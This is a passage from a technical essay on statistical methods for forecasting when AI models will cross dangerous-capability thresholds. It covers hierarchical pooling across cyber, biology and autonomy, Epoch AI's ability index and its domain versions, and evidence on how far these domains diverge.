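The standard teaching example of a hierarchical model, one with two or more levels like the model above, is Rubin's analysis of trials of coaching for the SAT, the American college admissions test, in eight schools (*Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, 1981). *Multiple comparisons using multilevel models*, by Gelman, Hill and Yajima, lists each school's estimated gain in points, with its standard error in brackets: 28 (15), 8 (10), −3 (16), 7 (11), −1 (9), 1 (11), 18 (10) and 12 (18).

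Estimating each school separately gives the first school a gain of 28 points, which is probably large partly by luck because it is the largest of eight noisy estimates. Complete pooling gives every school a gain of 7.7 points, with a standard error of 4.1. The data don't contradict this, because the eight estimates are no further apart than noise alone would typically make them. Moderate differences between the schools are also quite possible, since standard errors of 9 to 18 points would hide them. If the true gains have a spread of 5 points, partial pooling gives the first school's own result a weight of 0.1 and lowers its estimate from 28 to about 10.

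Biology in the three-domain example resembles this school. Its estimate is both the most extreme and the noisiest, so some of its apparent slowness is probably due to chance in the sample. This is the best argument for moving its estimate, but it holds only if the analyst had no reason to expect biology to be slow.

That condition seems to hold in the schools data. TensorFlow's *Eight schools* explains that nobody had a prior reason to believe that any programme was more effective than the others, or that some were more similar to each other than to the rest. That makes the schools exchangeable, which is much harder to claim for cyber, biology and autonomy.

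Eight groups also give little information about the spread τ, and three give far less. A Bayesian analyst therefore gives τ its own prior distribution, and with few groups the choice of prior can matter a lot. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, found serious problems with a popular family of supposedly neutral priors. For small numbers of groups, he recommended half-t priors, which allow any positive spread but can make very large ones unlikely. The example above used a single value of τ. A model with a prior on τ averages over many values, so its intervals are usually wider.

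### Pooling AI test scores

The best-developed use of these models on AI evaluations is HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed it for evaluations with few results, including those with fewer than 20 data points. Small samples are common because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, according to AISI's *HiBayES* announcement.

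HiBayES usually works with passes and failures, so the noise at the lower level comes from the limited number of attempts. At the upper level, the log-odds of success in each domain vary around a common mean. Analysts can add more levels because repeated attempts are grouped by task, tasks by subdomain, and subdomains by domain. A low score on one reasoning test then lowers the estimate for another.

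In their first demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, with an estimated success rate of 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated rate of 84%. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there were about five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains' rates.

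Pooling barely changed the domain estimates. An ordinary 95% interval for 1,257 answers at 47% runs from 44% to 50%, and the hierarchical one runs from 44% to 49%. This follows from the weight formula, because with over a thousand answers s is tiny, w is close to 1, and the estimate borrows almost nothing from the others. Luettgau and colleagues attribute the hierarchical intervals being wider than the conventional error bars to shrinkage, but they are comparing 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error.

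Their third demonstration is closer to the problem of sparse data. They ran four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task. If a model's true success rate on a task is one half, the estimate from ten attempts has a standard error of 16 percentage points. On most tasks, a model passed every attempt or failed every one. A statistical model that allowed success rates to vary more from task to task predicted the data better than a standard one, according to a measure that penalises unnecessary complexity.

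This matters for pooling because an analyst who uses the wrong noise model will usually get the wrong s. If a domain's results are noisier than the analyst thinks, the formula will put too much weight on them and move the estimate too little.

None of the three demonstrations checks pooled and unpooled estimates from small samples against a known answer, so the claim about small samples rests on general statistical theory and experience in other fields. HiBayES estimates how well AI models perform now, but a forecast needs growth rates. Luettgau and colleagues suggest it could later be used to predict, for example, the results of human uplift studies from automated tests, or one AI model's abilities from those of another by the same developer.

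### Pooling short time series

In a simulation, the true answers are known. Brugnara, Multerer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets*, simulated 20 ecosystems in which the numbers of hares and lynx rise and fall in cycles. The same pair of equations governs every ecosystem, but the four growth and death parameters differ. For each ecosystem, they kept only five noisy counts of the two species, at random times over 27 years, and then tried to recover the full population curves in three ways.

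| Method | Error in population curves | Relative error in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, each series alone | 17.17 | 0.20 |
| Bayesian, each series alone | 11.77 | 0.12 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian | 8.26 | 0.07 |

The error in the curves is a root mean square, in thousands of animals. The hierarchical model more than halved the error of least squares, but about 60% of that improvement came from using the Bayesian method on each series alone. This method averages over all the plausible parameter values, while least squares picks a single best set, which can be badly wrong with only five observations. Pooling then reduced the error from 11.77 to 8.26, or by 30%. Forecasters who now extend a single fitted line could get the Bayesian improvement without any data from other domains.

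The benefit of pooling varied between ecosystems, consistent with the weight formula. Pooling added little when the five observations happened to come at informative times, because the separate Bayesian fit was already accurate. The gain was large when they came at uninformative times.

Pooling also made the 95% intervals for the parameters about 40% narrower. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the true values often enough. Brugnara and colleagues argue that they do, because the hierarchical model also scored better on a measure that penalises both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence (3.59 compared with 5.18, where lower is better). That is decent evidence, but they don't report how often the intervals contained the true values, which would test calibration directly.

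The simulation favoured pooling in ways that AI forecasting does not. The researchers generated all 20 ecosystems from one shared distribution, so the hierarchical model's main assumption was true by construction. They also gave every method the correct equations, whereas nobody knows the right curve for AI capabilities. The scores measure how well each method reconstructed the populations, and the researchers report no separate test on the years after the observations end, which are the years that matter for forecasting a crossing date.

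A simpler example in the same paper is closer to the case of biology, where a trial may provide one comparison at one date. Brugnara and colleagues simulated 50 systems that each approach a steady level at their own speed. They kept two measurements from each of 48 systems and one from each of the other two. One measurement can't determine both a speed and a final level, so fitting either of those two systems on its own leaves a huge range of possible curves. The hierarchical model gave narrow ranges for them, about as good as those from a model given the true distribution of speeds and levels, because data from the other systems showed that the speeds are all nearly the same. Each of those two systems could draw on 49 others, while biology could draw only on cyber and autonomy.

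## A common ability scale across many benchmarks

The two-level model of growth rates uses only each domain's trend, but a second way of sharing information uses the individual scores. The analyst assumes that each AI model has a single underlying ability, places all models and benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale, and uses a model's results on some benchmarks to predict its results on others.

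### Ability, difficulty and slope

The method comes from item response theory, which testing experts developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. Each AI model m has an ability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is a logistic function of the slope times the difference between ability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

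A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. In log-odds the curve becomes a straight line, where p is the expected score:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 75% on the first and 40% on the second, so the second must be 15 points harder on the ability scale. Model B has taken only the first benchmark and scored 60%, which puts B 7 points below A. The formula gives B an expected score of 25% on the second benchmark.

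This prediction depends on model A as a link between the two tests and on the second benchmark's slope, which a single score can't determine. With a slope of 0.2, B's expected score would be 14%. Real fits use many overlapping results to estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

Giving each model a single ability is a form of complete pooling, because a model then has the same ability in cyber, biology and autonomy. Scores can still rise at different speeds in different domains, since benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope. But apart from noise, the models must rank in the same order on every benchmark.

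### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the framework behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values, to fit the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

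In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its ECI methodology with a Bayesian version to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks, including Cybench and ExploitBench for cyber and METR's time horizons for autonomy. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed.

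Observed scores scatter around the expected score, which we can call μ. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they follow a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The noise shrinks towards both ends of the range, and each benchmark has its own σ_b.

The index gives ability and difficulty flat priors, which treat every value in a very wide range as equally likely before any scores are seen. It therefore doesn't pull a model's ability towards the average of other models. Slope and noise have hierarchical priors, which partially pool information across benchmarks rather than domains, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope close to the typical one.

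Epoch AI also leaves release dates, computing power and developer names out of the index, so the rise in ability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. However, this means the index can't take into account that a developer's new flagship is usually better than its last one, which would help with models that have few test results.

The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The intervals for all other models describe their positions relative to those two. Epoch AI illustrates the role of the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

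| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose a model has not been tested on ARC-AGI, and its other results give an estimated ability of 150, with a 90% interval from 148 to 153. Its expected score is 72%, ranging from 63% to 83% across that interval. The actual score would vary more because of noise. If σ_b is 0.1, near the centre of Epoch AI's prior, the noise alone has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so a score of 60% would not be surprising.

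The same formula gives the standard error of an ability estimate from a single score, which is roughly 2σ_b / (α_b √(μ(1 − μ))). With σ_b at 0.1, a score of 50% gives a standard error of about 5 points on WeirdML and 2 points on ARC-AGI. The error grows as a benchmark saturates. On ARC-AGI, it is over 4 points at a score of 95% and almost 10 at 99%.

Perfect scores are especially hard to use because they put no upper limit on a model's ability. The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 99.9% before fitting. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% requires an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% requires only 22. The choice of replacement score could therefore affect the ability estimates, and Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*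 that it does. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which should limit the problem.

A more basic limitation, noted in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, is that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly for biology could therefore be dangerous even with a modest general ability score.

### From ability to a crossing date

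The index measures the ability of existing AI models, so a forecast also needs a statistical model of how ability changes over time. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the record-setting models. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Forecasting on a common scale raises all the same difficulties of choosing a curve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend. A line rising 14 points a year through the record-setting models up to June 2026 reaches about 168 in early November, so the model is roughly five months ahead of the trend. The gap is approximate because Epoch AI published the trend before rebuilding the index.

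With a growth rate g for ability, even a single test result gives a crossing date. If the best model now scores p and the threshold is a score of p*, the time until the crossing is

T = [log(p* / (1 − p*)) − log(p / (1 − p))] / (α_b g)

The difficulty cancels out, leaving only the slope and the growth rate. Suppose the best model scores 30% on a new biology test and the threshold is 80%. If ability grows 14 points a year, the crossing is two years away if the test has WeirdML's slope and nine months away if it has ARC-AGI's. That range is wide, but a trend fitted to this test alone couldn't give any date from one result. Testing a few older and weaker models would let the analyst estimate the slope and narrow the range without waiting for new releases.

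The method works badly when scores are close to zero, as they often are on the newest and hardest tests. With a slope of 0.12, the forecast changes by eight months depending on whether the best model scores 1% or 3%, a difference of two tasks on a 100-task test. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the results are on the flat part of the curve. Overestimating difficulty makes the forecast crossing too late, which is more dangerous for a warning than too early.

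Their own forecast was for general ability. On their scale, where GPT-5 is about 2.65, the highest ability had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending this trend gave about 4.4 by October 2028. To make this easier to interpret, they fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both measurements, and checked it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same exercise.

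This is useful evidence that results on other tests can predict an autonomy measure, but it is weaker than it looks. Scores on nearly all tests have risen since 2019, and any two rising series will correlate strongly. A harder test would be to predict which of several models released in the same month has the longest horizon.

Ho and colleagues convert their 2028 forecast to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. These must be weeks of 168 hours, because their formula converts an ability of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is nearly a year of work at 40 hours a week. The same trend line implies a horizon of about 39 hours for November 2026. That month, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks.

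They also note in a footnote that one could use the extrapolated ability to forecast individual benchmarks, especially those with few results, which is very close to what a forecaster of dangerous capabilities wants. They caution that the analyst should check whether the benchmark depends on some separate skill, and that if it does, extending that benchmark's own results may work better. How well the formula fits sparse benchmarks remains unclear. On average it explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40, but a new biology test may have only three or four results.

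A common scale might also give earlier warning that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which ability suddenly began growing twice as fast, and looked for a break in the fitted trend. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, their method detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thought there was a one-in-three chance that progress had just doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that probability only to 57% at the average false-alarm rate, even if the method never missed a real change.

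On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the factor of two required for a detection. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, which makes the result more credible than the false-alarm rate alone would suggest.

### Putting difficulty into human time

Points on an ability scale mean little to someone writing a safety framework. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tied a similar scale to human working time. They worked with individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks, so each task has its own difficulty and slope. Their data record which models succeeded on METR's 170 tasks and on tasks from four other collections, including SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) and Cybench (hacking competition challenges). About half of the possible model–task pairs had a result.

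METR's tasks have human completion times, so Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line from estimated difficulty to the logarithm of those times. The line explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. They then used the line to predict human times for other tasks from AI results alone. For Cybench, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the first human team's recorded solve time. They left out tasks that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates would be unreliable. Those are probably the hardest tasks, which matter most for a threshold that models haven't reached.

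This gives analysts a common unit for pooling, so they could express growth in both cyber and autonomy in doublings of human time without paying for a new human study in each domain. It would help less in biology, where the important results often compare groups of people in a laboratory rather than record whether an AI model passes a task.

Liu and colleagues estimate that the 50% time horizon doubles about every six months and call this independent support for METR's findings. Some agreement is expected, because their fit includes METR's tasks and uses METR's human times to set the scale. Their estimate is close to METR's long-run doubling time but much longer than its latest figure of 3.6 months. Their data run from GPT-2 to models from late 2025, so the recent faster growth has little effect on their estimate.

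Their straight line is also in tension with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AIs. A line can fit well over a very wide range of task lengths and still be wrong somewhere in the middle, so anyone using it to convert abilities into hours should check its fit near the threshold.

A model's "general ability" score also depends on the benchmarks used. Epoch AI's scale ranked Gemini 3 Pro first among the models of the time, while Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first, which they suspect is because the two scales use different sets of benchmarks.

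### Domain versions of the index

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that for the first two, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' abilities using only scores from that domain. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the domain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a general ability of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The 170 means that the model's mathematics scores are those expected of a model with a general ability of 170.

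These indices show which models are unusually strong in a domain, but they can't show whether the whole domain is improving faster than others. Suppose every developer's models improved twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else. Mathematics scores would rise quickly as general ability rose, so the general fit would give the mathematics benchmarks steep slopes. With those slopes held fixed in the second fit, a modest rise in ability would be enough to explain the rise in scores, and the mathematics index would grow at about the same rate as the general one. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against using the domain indices to compare long-term trends, although they can reveal a sudden jump.

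Epoch AI builds its Cyber index differently because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. It adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set and fits them all together with the older least-squares method. It then keeps the fitted difficulties and slopes and estimates each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. Because this fit is separate, the Cyber index can lag behind updates to the general index. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber ability estimate but too few other results for a general one.

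The first version, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen sets of tests. These are some of them:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AISI capture-the-flag suites | Break into systems to find hidden "flags", at four levels | Average success on one attempt |
| AISI cyber ranges | Carry out a long attack on a simulated network | Average share of steps completed |
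| CyberGym | Crash programs using descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities | Success on one attempt, with 95% as the maximum |
| ExploitGym | Run its own code by exploiting some of 898 real vulnerabilities | Success on one attempt, with about 65% as the maximum |
| SCONE-Bench | Exploit 405 smart contracts | Success in any of eight attempts |
| OpenAI cyber ranges | Complete attacks on 15 emulated networks | Success in any of sixteen attempts |
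| CTI-REALM | Write rules that detect attacks | Average reward |

Most of these tests measure the ability to exploit weaknesses. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, and CTI-REALM is the only test of defence. A forecast based on the Cyber index is therefore mainly a forecast of exploit development. Forecasting when models will cross a threshold that depends on finding new vulnerabilities would require other evidence.

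The common scale handles some of the differences in scoring. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would succeed at least once in sixteen independent attempts 97% of the time, so the OpenAI ranges look easier than their content suggests. The fit gives them a lower difficulty, which is fine as long as every model gets sixteen attempts. The lower maximum scores correct for faulty or impossible tasks. Without that correction, a model that had solved every solvable task in ExploitGym would appear stuck at 65%.

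The weights are harder to defend. Ho and colleagues point out that the fit is weighted by benchmark, not by question, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its questions' influence. In the Cyber index, each of AISI's four levels counts as a separate benchmark, while the 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym count as one. A model that happened to suit AISI's style of task would therefore get a higher cyber ability than if the four levels counted as one benchmark.

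### General ability plus a domain deviation

A single ability makes all domains move together, and the domain indices can't measure separate trends. A model that joins the common scale to partial pooling avoids both problems, at least in principle. Write δ_{m,d} for the amount by which model m's ability in domain d differs from its general ability. For a benchmark b in that domain,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_b (C_m + δ_{m,d} − D_b)

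General ability and the deviation each have a trend over the release date x_m, measured from some fixed starting date:

C_m = a + g x_m + error

δ_{m,d} = h_d x_m + error

The domain's ability then grows at a rate of g + h_d. The extra growth rates h_d come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the between-domain spread. This is the two-level model of growth rates again, with g as the common mean. If τ and all the deviations are zero, all domains share a single ability.

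The model pools two things. It moves each domain's growth rate towards the general one, and it moves each AI model's deviation towards the domain's usual deviation at that date. The crossing date for a threshold score p* follows from

T = [D_b + log(p* / (1 − p*)) / α_b − C_m − δ_{m,d}] / (g + h_d)

with the best current model's values for C_m and δ_{m,d}.

In an invented example, the best model has a general ability of 174, general ability grows by 14 points a year, and a biology threshold corresponds to an ability of 192. The few biology results suggest that the model's biology ability is 8 points below its general ability (standard error 5) and that biology ability grows by 8 points a year (standard error 8). If deviations typically have a spread of 3 points around zero and τ is 4 points a year, the weight on the biology data is 0.26 for the deviation and 0.2 for the growth rate.

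| Method | Biology ability now | Growth per year | Time to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology results alone | 166 | 8 | 3.3 years |
| General ability plus deviation | 172 | 12.8 | 1.6 years |
| Common ability only | 174 | 14 | 1.3 years |

The combined forecast is close to the common one because the biology data are so noisy. As before, the result depends on the assumed spreads.

The combined model also has the problem that prevents the domain indices from showing trends. Among leading models, ability and release date rise together, so steep slopes and fast domain growth predict nearly the same scores. For a test with a good series of its own scores, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because the crossing date depends on the slope multiplied by the growth rate. It does matter for a new test in the same domain, because fast growth would carry over to that test but the old tests'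 slopes would not.

Recent weaker models could distinguish between the two explanations. If a small model from 2026 has the same general ability as a leading model from 2024 but scores much higher on cyber tests, then cyber ability has grown faster than general ability. If the two models' cyber scores are the same, the tests probably have steep slopes. Evaluators estimating domain trends therefore have a reason to run dangerous-capability tests on cheap new models, even those that pose little risk.

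## How much cyber, biology and autonomy differ

In the last example, biology was forecast to cross its threshold in 1.3 to 3.3 years, depending on how far the analyst let biology depart from general ability. The spreads behind those figures were guesses, and choosing realistic ones requires some idea of how much the domains differ.

Two domains can differ in level, with today's best models further along in one than in the other. They can also differ in growth rate, so that the gap widens or closes over time. Their tests can differ in how much scores rise with the same improvement in general ability, which is the slope α_b on the common scale.

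Differences in level between domains do little harm to the forecast, because the two-level model pools growth rates and gives each domain its own level. A domain can be years behind the others without biasing it, as long as the gap stays about the same. Pooling levels too would help little. If levels have a standard deviation of three doublings across domains, and the standard error of one domain's level is half a doubling, the best estimate of that level puts 97% of the weight on the domain's own data.

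Pooling can use growth rates, provided that they vary little compared with the noise in each estimate. Differences in how strongly tests respond to general ability are harder to handle because they look like differences in growth. If one test has twice the slope of another, its log-odds rise twice as fast even though ability grows at the same rate. Time horizons have the same problem, since a small gain in ability doubles the horizon several times where tasks barely get harder for AIs as they get longer.

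### Time horizons outside software

A broad comparison of growth rates dates from July 2025, when METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks:

| Type of task | Best models' 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
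| Self-driving | Not comparable (different method) | About 0.6 doublings a year |

The computer-use gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings is a large difference in level. METR described computer use as about two years behind the other tasks but improving at a similar speed, so an analyst could pool its growth rate with software's. Self-driving has a doubling time of about 20 months, so including it would lower the common mean growth rate.

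Doubling times of 2 to 6 months correspond to 6 to 2 doublings a year. Some of that range is measurement error, because for some benchmarks METR had only an overall score for each model. One score can't determine both the horizon and the steepness β, so METR assumed the average β from its own tasks, about 0.6. It checked this assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where it had enough detail to estimate β. The true β was much higher, so the assumption made a difference in steepness look like faster growth.

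Time horizons are not very informative for some tasks. Success on video questions hardly depended on the length of the video, and the price of a freelance software job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR's main analysis excluded any benchmark on which most models had a β, which measures how strongly success depends on task length, below 0.25. An analyst adding a biology test to a pooled model of horizons should run the same check first, since a laboratory task can take days only because cells need that long to grow.

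Only cyber and autonomy have growth rates to compare, and the result depends on which data series the analyst picks. AISI compared its own cyber trend with METR's software data at 80% reliability and found doubling times of 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 months for software, or 2.6 and 2.9 doublings a year. Leaving out any one model gave a cyber doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two domains could easily be growing at the same rate.

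The cyber and autonomy trends look very different at 50% reliability. Lyptus Research's cyber doubling time since 2024 is 5.7 months, or 2.1 doublings a year, while METR's on its enlarged suite is 89 days for models released since 2024, or 4.1 doublings a year. This gap suggests a between-domain spread τ of about 1.4 doublings a year, compared with about 0.2 at 80% reliability. Lyptus's longer trend is also slower than METR's, with a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder, compared with METR's long-run figure of about six and a half months.

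Some evidence suggests that growth rates in different domains at least change together. The acceleration that Epoch AI found around the time of the first reasoning models appeared in its general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A shared change like this helps pooling if the differences between domains stay roughly the same. But these metrics lean towards mathematics, software and other work with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about biology.

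### How far a model departs from its general ability

For recent leading models, the domain indices differ little from the general index. A September 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page gives Claude Fable 5.1 a general ability of 164 and a software engineering ability of 167. GPT-6 Astra's largest gap, in mathematics, was four points.

Epoch AI measured gains of 14 points a year for the leading models, so four points is about three and a half months of progress. Four points is also not much larger than the uncertainty in one model's general ability. For example, the 90% interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from 158.9 to 164.7.

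Some gaps persist across a developer's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were above their general index in software in most generations. They were below it in mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point. The crossing date in a domain therefore depends partly on which developer releases the next leading model. A forecaster still can't tell from these gaps which domain is improving faster.

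Another way to measure these departures is to split the variation in test results into parts. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this for 29,923 attempts by 54 models at tasks from nine agent benchmarks. The attempts used 13 different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Each source of variation has its own standard deviation, in log-odds:

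| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (some are harder than others) | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |
| Model (some are better on all benchmarks) | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Model on a particular benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |

The largest variation by far is between benchmarks, but it is a difference in level. The two model rows matter more for sharing information between benchmarks. Their squares are 0.61 and 0.27, so about 69% of the variation between models on a benchmark carries over to other benchmarks, leaving aside scaffolds and individual tasks. If the general figure stays at 0.78, that share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, based on the interval for the benchmark-specific figure.

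On a benchmark with a slope of 0.12, a deviation of 0.52 in log-odds equals about four points on Epoch AI's scale. Two quite different methods therefore roughly agree on how much individual models vary. The 3-point spread in the last example was realistic for tasks like those in the nine benchmarks, which cover web browsing, scientific programming, software, customer service and similar work. None of the nine tests cyberattack or dangerous biology, where deviations could well be larger.

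Scaffolds may matter as much as models do, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, which is a reason for caution about any comparison between domains. If cyber evaluators use one scaffold and biology evaluators another, an apparent difference between the domains could come from the scaffolds.

### Does one general ability still explain the scores?

If a single ability explained nearly all the variation in scores, an analyst could set τ close to zero and forecast biology from the common scale. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, code and science. The weighted average of the scores that captured the most variation accounted for 90% of the variance. Part of this is due to the passage of time, since newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed a straight-line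 time trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%.

The lower figure better indicates how well one test predicts another for models of the same date. Neither figure shows whether scores in different domains rise at the same rate, because two scores can be almost perfectly correlated while one rises twice as fast as the other.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it because the later group has only four models. With so few, the first factor would typically explain over half the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

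Correlations between benchmarks suggest that scores in one subject predict scores in a different subject only slightly less well than they predict scores in the same subject. Across pairs of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. It warns that benchmarks covering a long period give higher correlations, for the same reason as in Krakauer's data.

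A much larger sample of models supports a general ability with deviations for each benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them modified copies of a few originals. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted left-out answers at least as well as any other structure, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone.

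However, a structure in which the benchmarks shared nothing had an error of only 0.22. It explained the correlations between questions worse than the other structures did, so the general factor does describe something in the data, but including it hardly improved the predictions. This is probably because the models had already answered plenty of questions from each benchmark, so data from the other benchmarks added little.

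The agent study includes a harder test of whether ability carries over to new benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues ranked models on four outside benchmarks, first by the pooled general ability and then by a plain average of their scores. Agreement with the actual rankings averaged 0.79 for the pooled ability and 0.46 for the plain average, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pooled ability did better on all four benchmarks, but three of them had only six or seven models in common with the study, and the advantage on each one could be due to chance.

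### Four skills instead of one

In 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index from one ability to four and added groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work (long tasks with tools), and older question-answering tests.

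Biology knowledge tests fell under scientific knowledge, with chemistry questions and research-level mathematics, rather than under agentic work. The cyber and autonomy results with usable trends come mostly from agentic tasks, so a pooled forecast for a biology knowledge test should draw more on results from other science questions than on cyber or autonomy results.

The levels also differed greatly. Every model since 2023 was above all the human groups in scientific knowledge, but in agentic work the best models were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist in August 2026. The researchers point out that the scientific knowledge result reflects recall across a wide field more than the ability to do science.

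Biology tests can also involve agentic work. In a separate 2026 suite, AI agents write code for laboratory robots, design DNA fragments and do other tasks that need both biology and software skills. Every agent tested did better than the median expert on every task, but the agents were weaker on tasks that needed new reasoning instead of published protocols. An analyst who treats "biology" as one domain averages over tests that depend on different skills.

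The four-skill model predicted left-out scores far better than a single-ability model did, by a margin about 30 times its standard error. Some of this gain may come from including human groups, who find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six per test-taker, and repeated fits gave different sets of skills without two extra assumptions. These were that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill, and that each release in a family of models probably improves on the last.

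Even then, four of ten runs reached a second solution that fit the scores equally well. It placed the human groups differently in agentic work, which moved the dates when AI models would overtake them by a few months to years. The statistical model's intervals were also too wide, since observed scores fell near the middle more often than they should have. Because there was so little data on each AI model, describing the skills more realistically meant the forecaster had to justify more assumptions.

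### Three domains barely determine τ

None of this gives a firm value for the spread of growth rates across cyber, biology and autonomy. In principle a Bayesian model can estimate τ from the growth rates themselves, but three domains provide very little information about it. This table reruns the invented example from the discussion of partial pooling, in which biology is four doublings from its threshold, and changes only τ:

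| τ (doublings a year) | Biology's pooled growth rate | Years to crossing | Chance of crossing within two years | Fit to the three growth rates (best τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 1.5 | Over 99% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.0 | 48% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 2.7 | 21% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 3.5 | 13% | 0.46 |
| No pooling | 1.00 | 4.0 | 11% | – |

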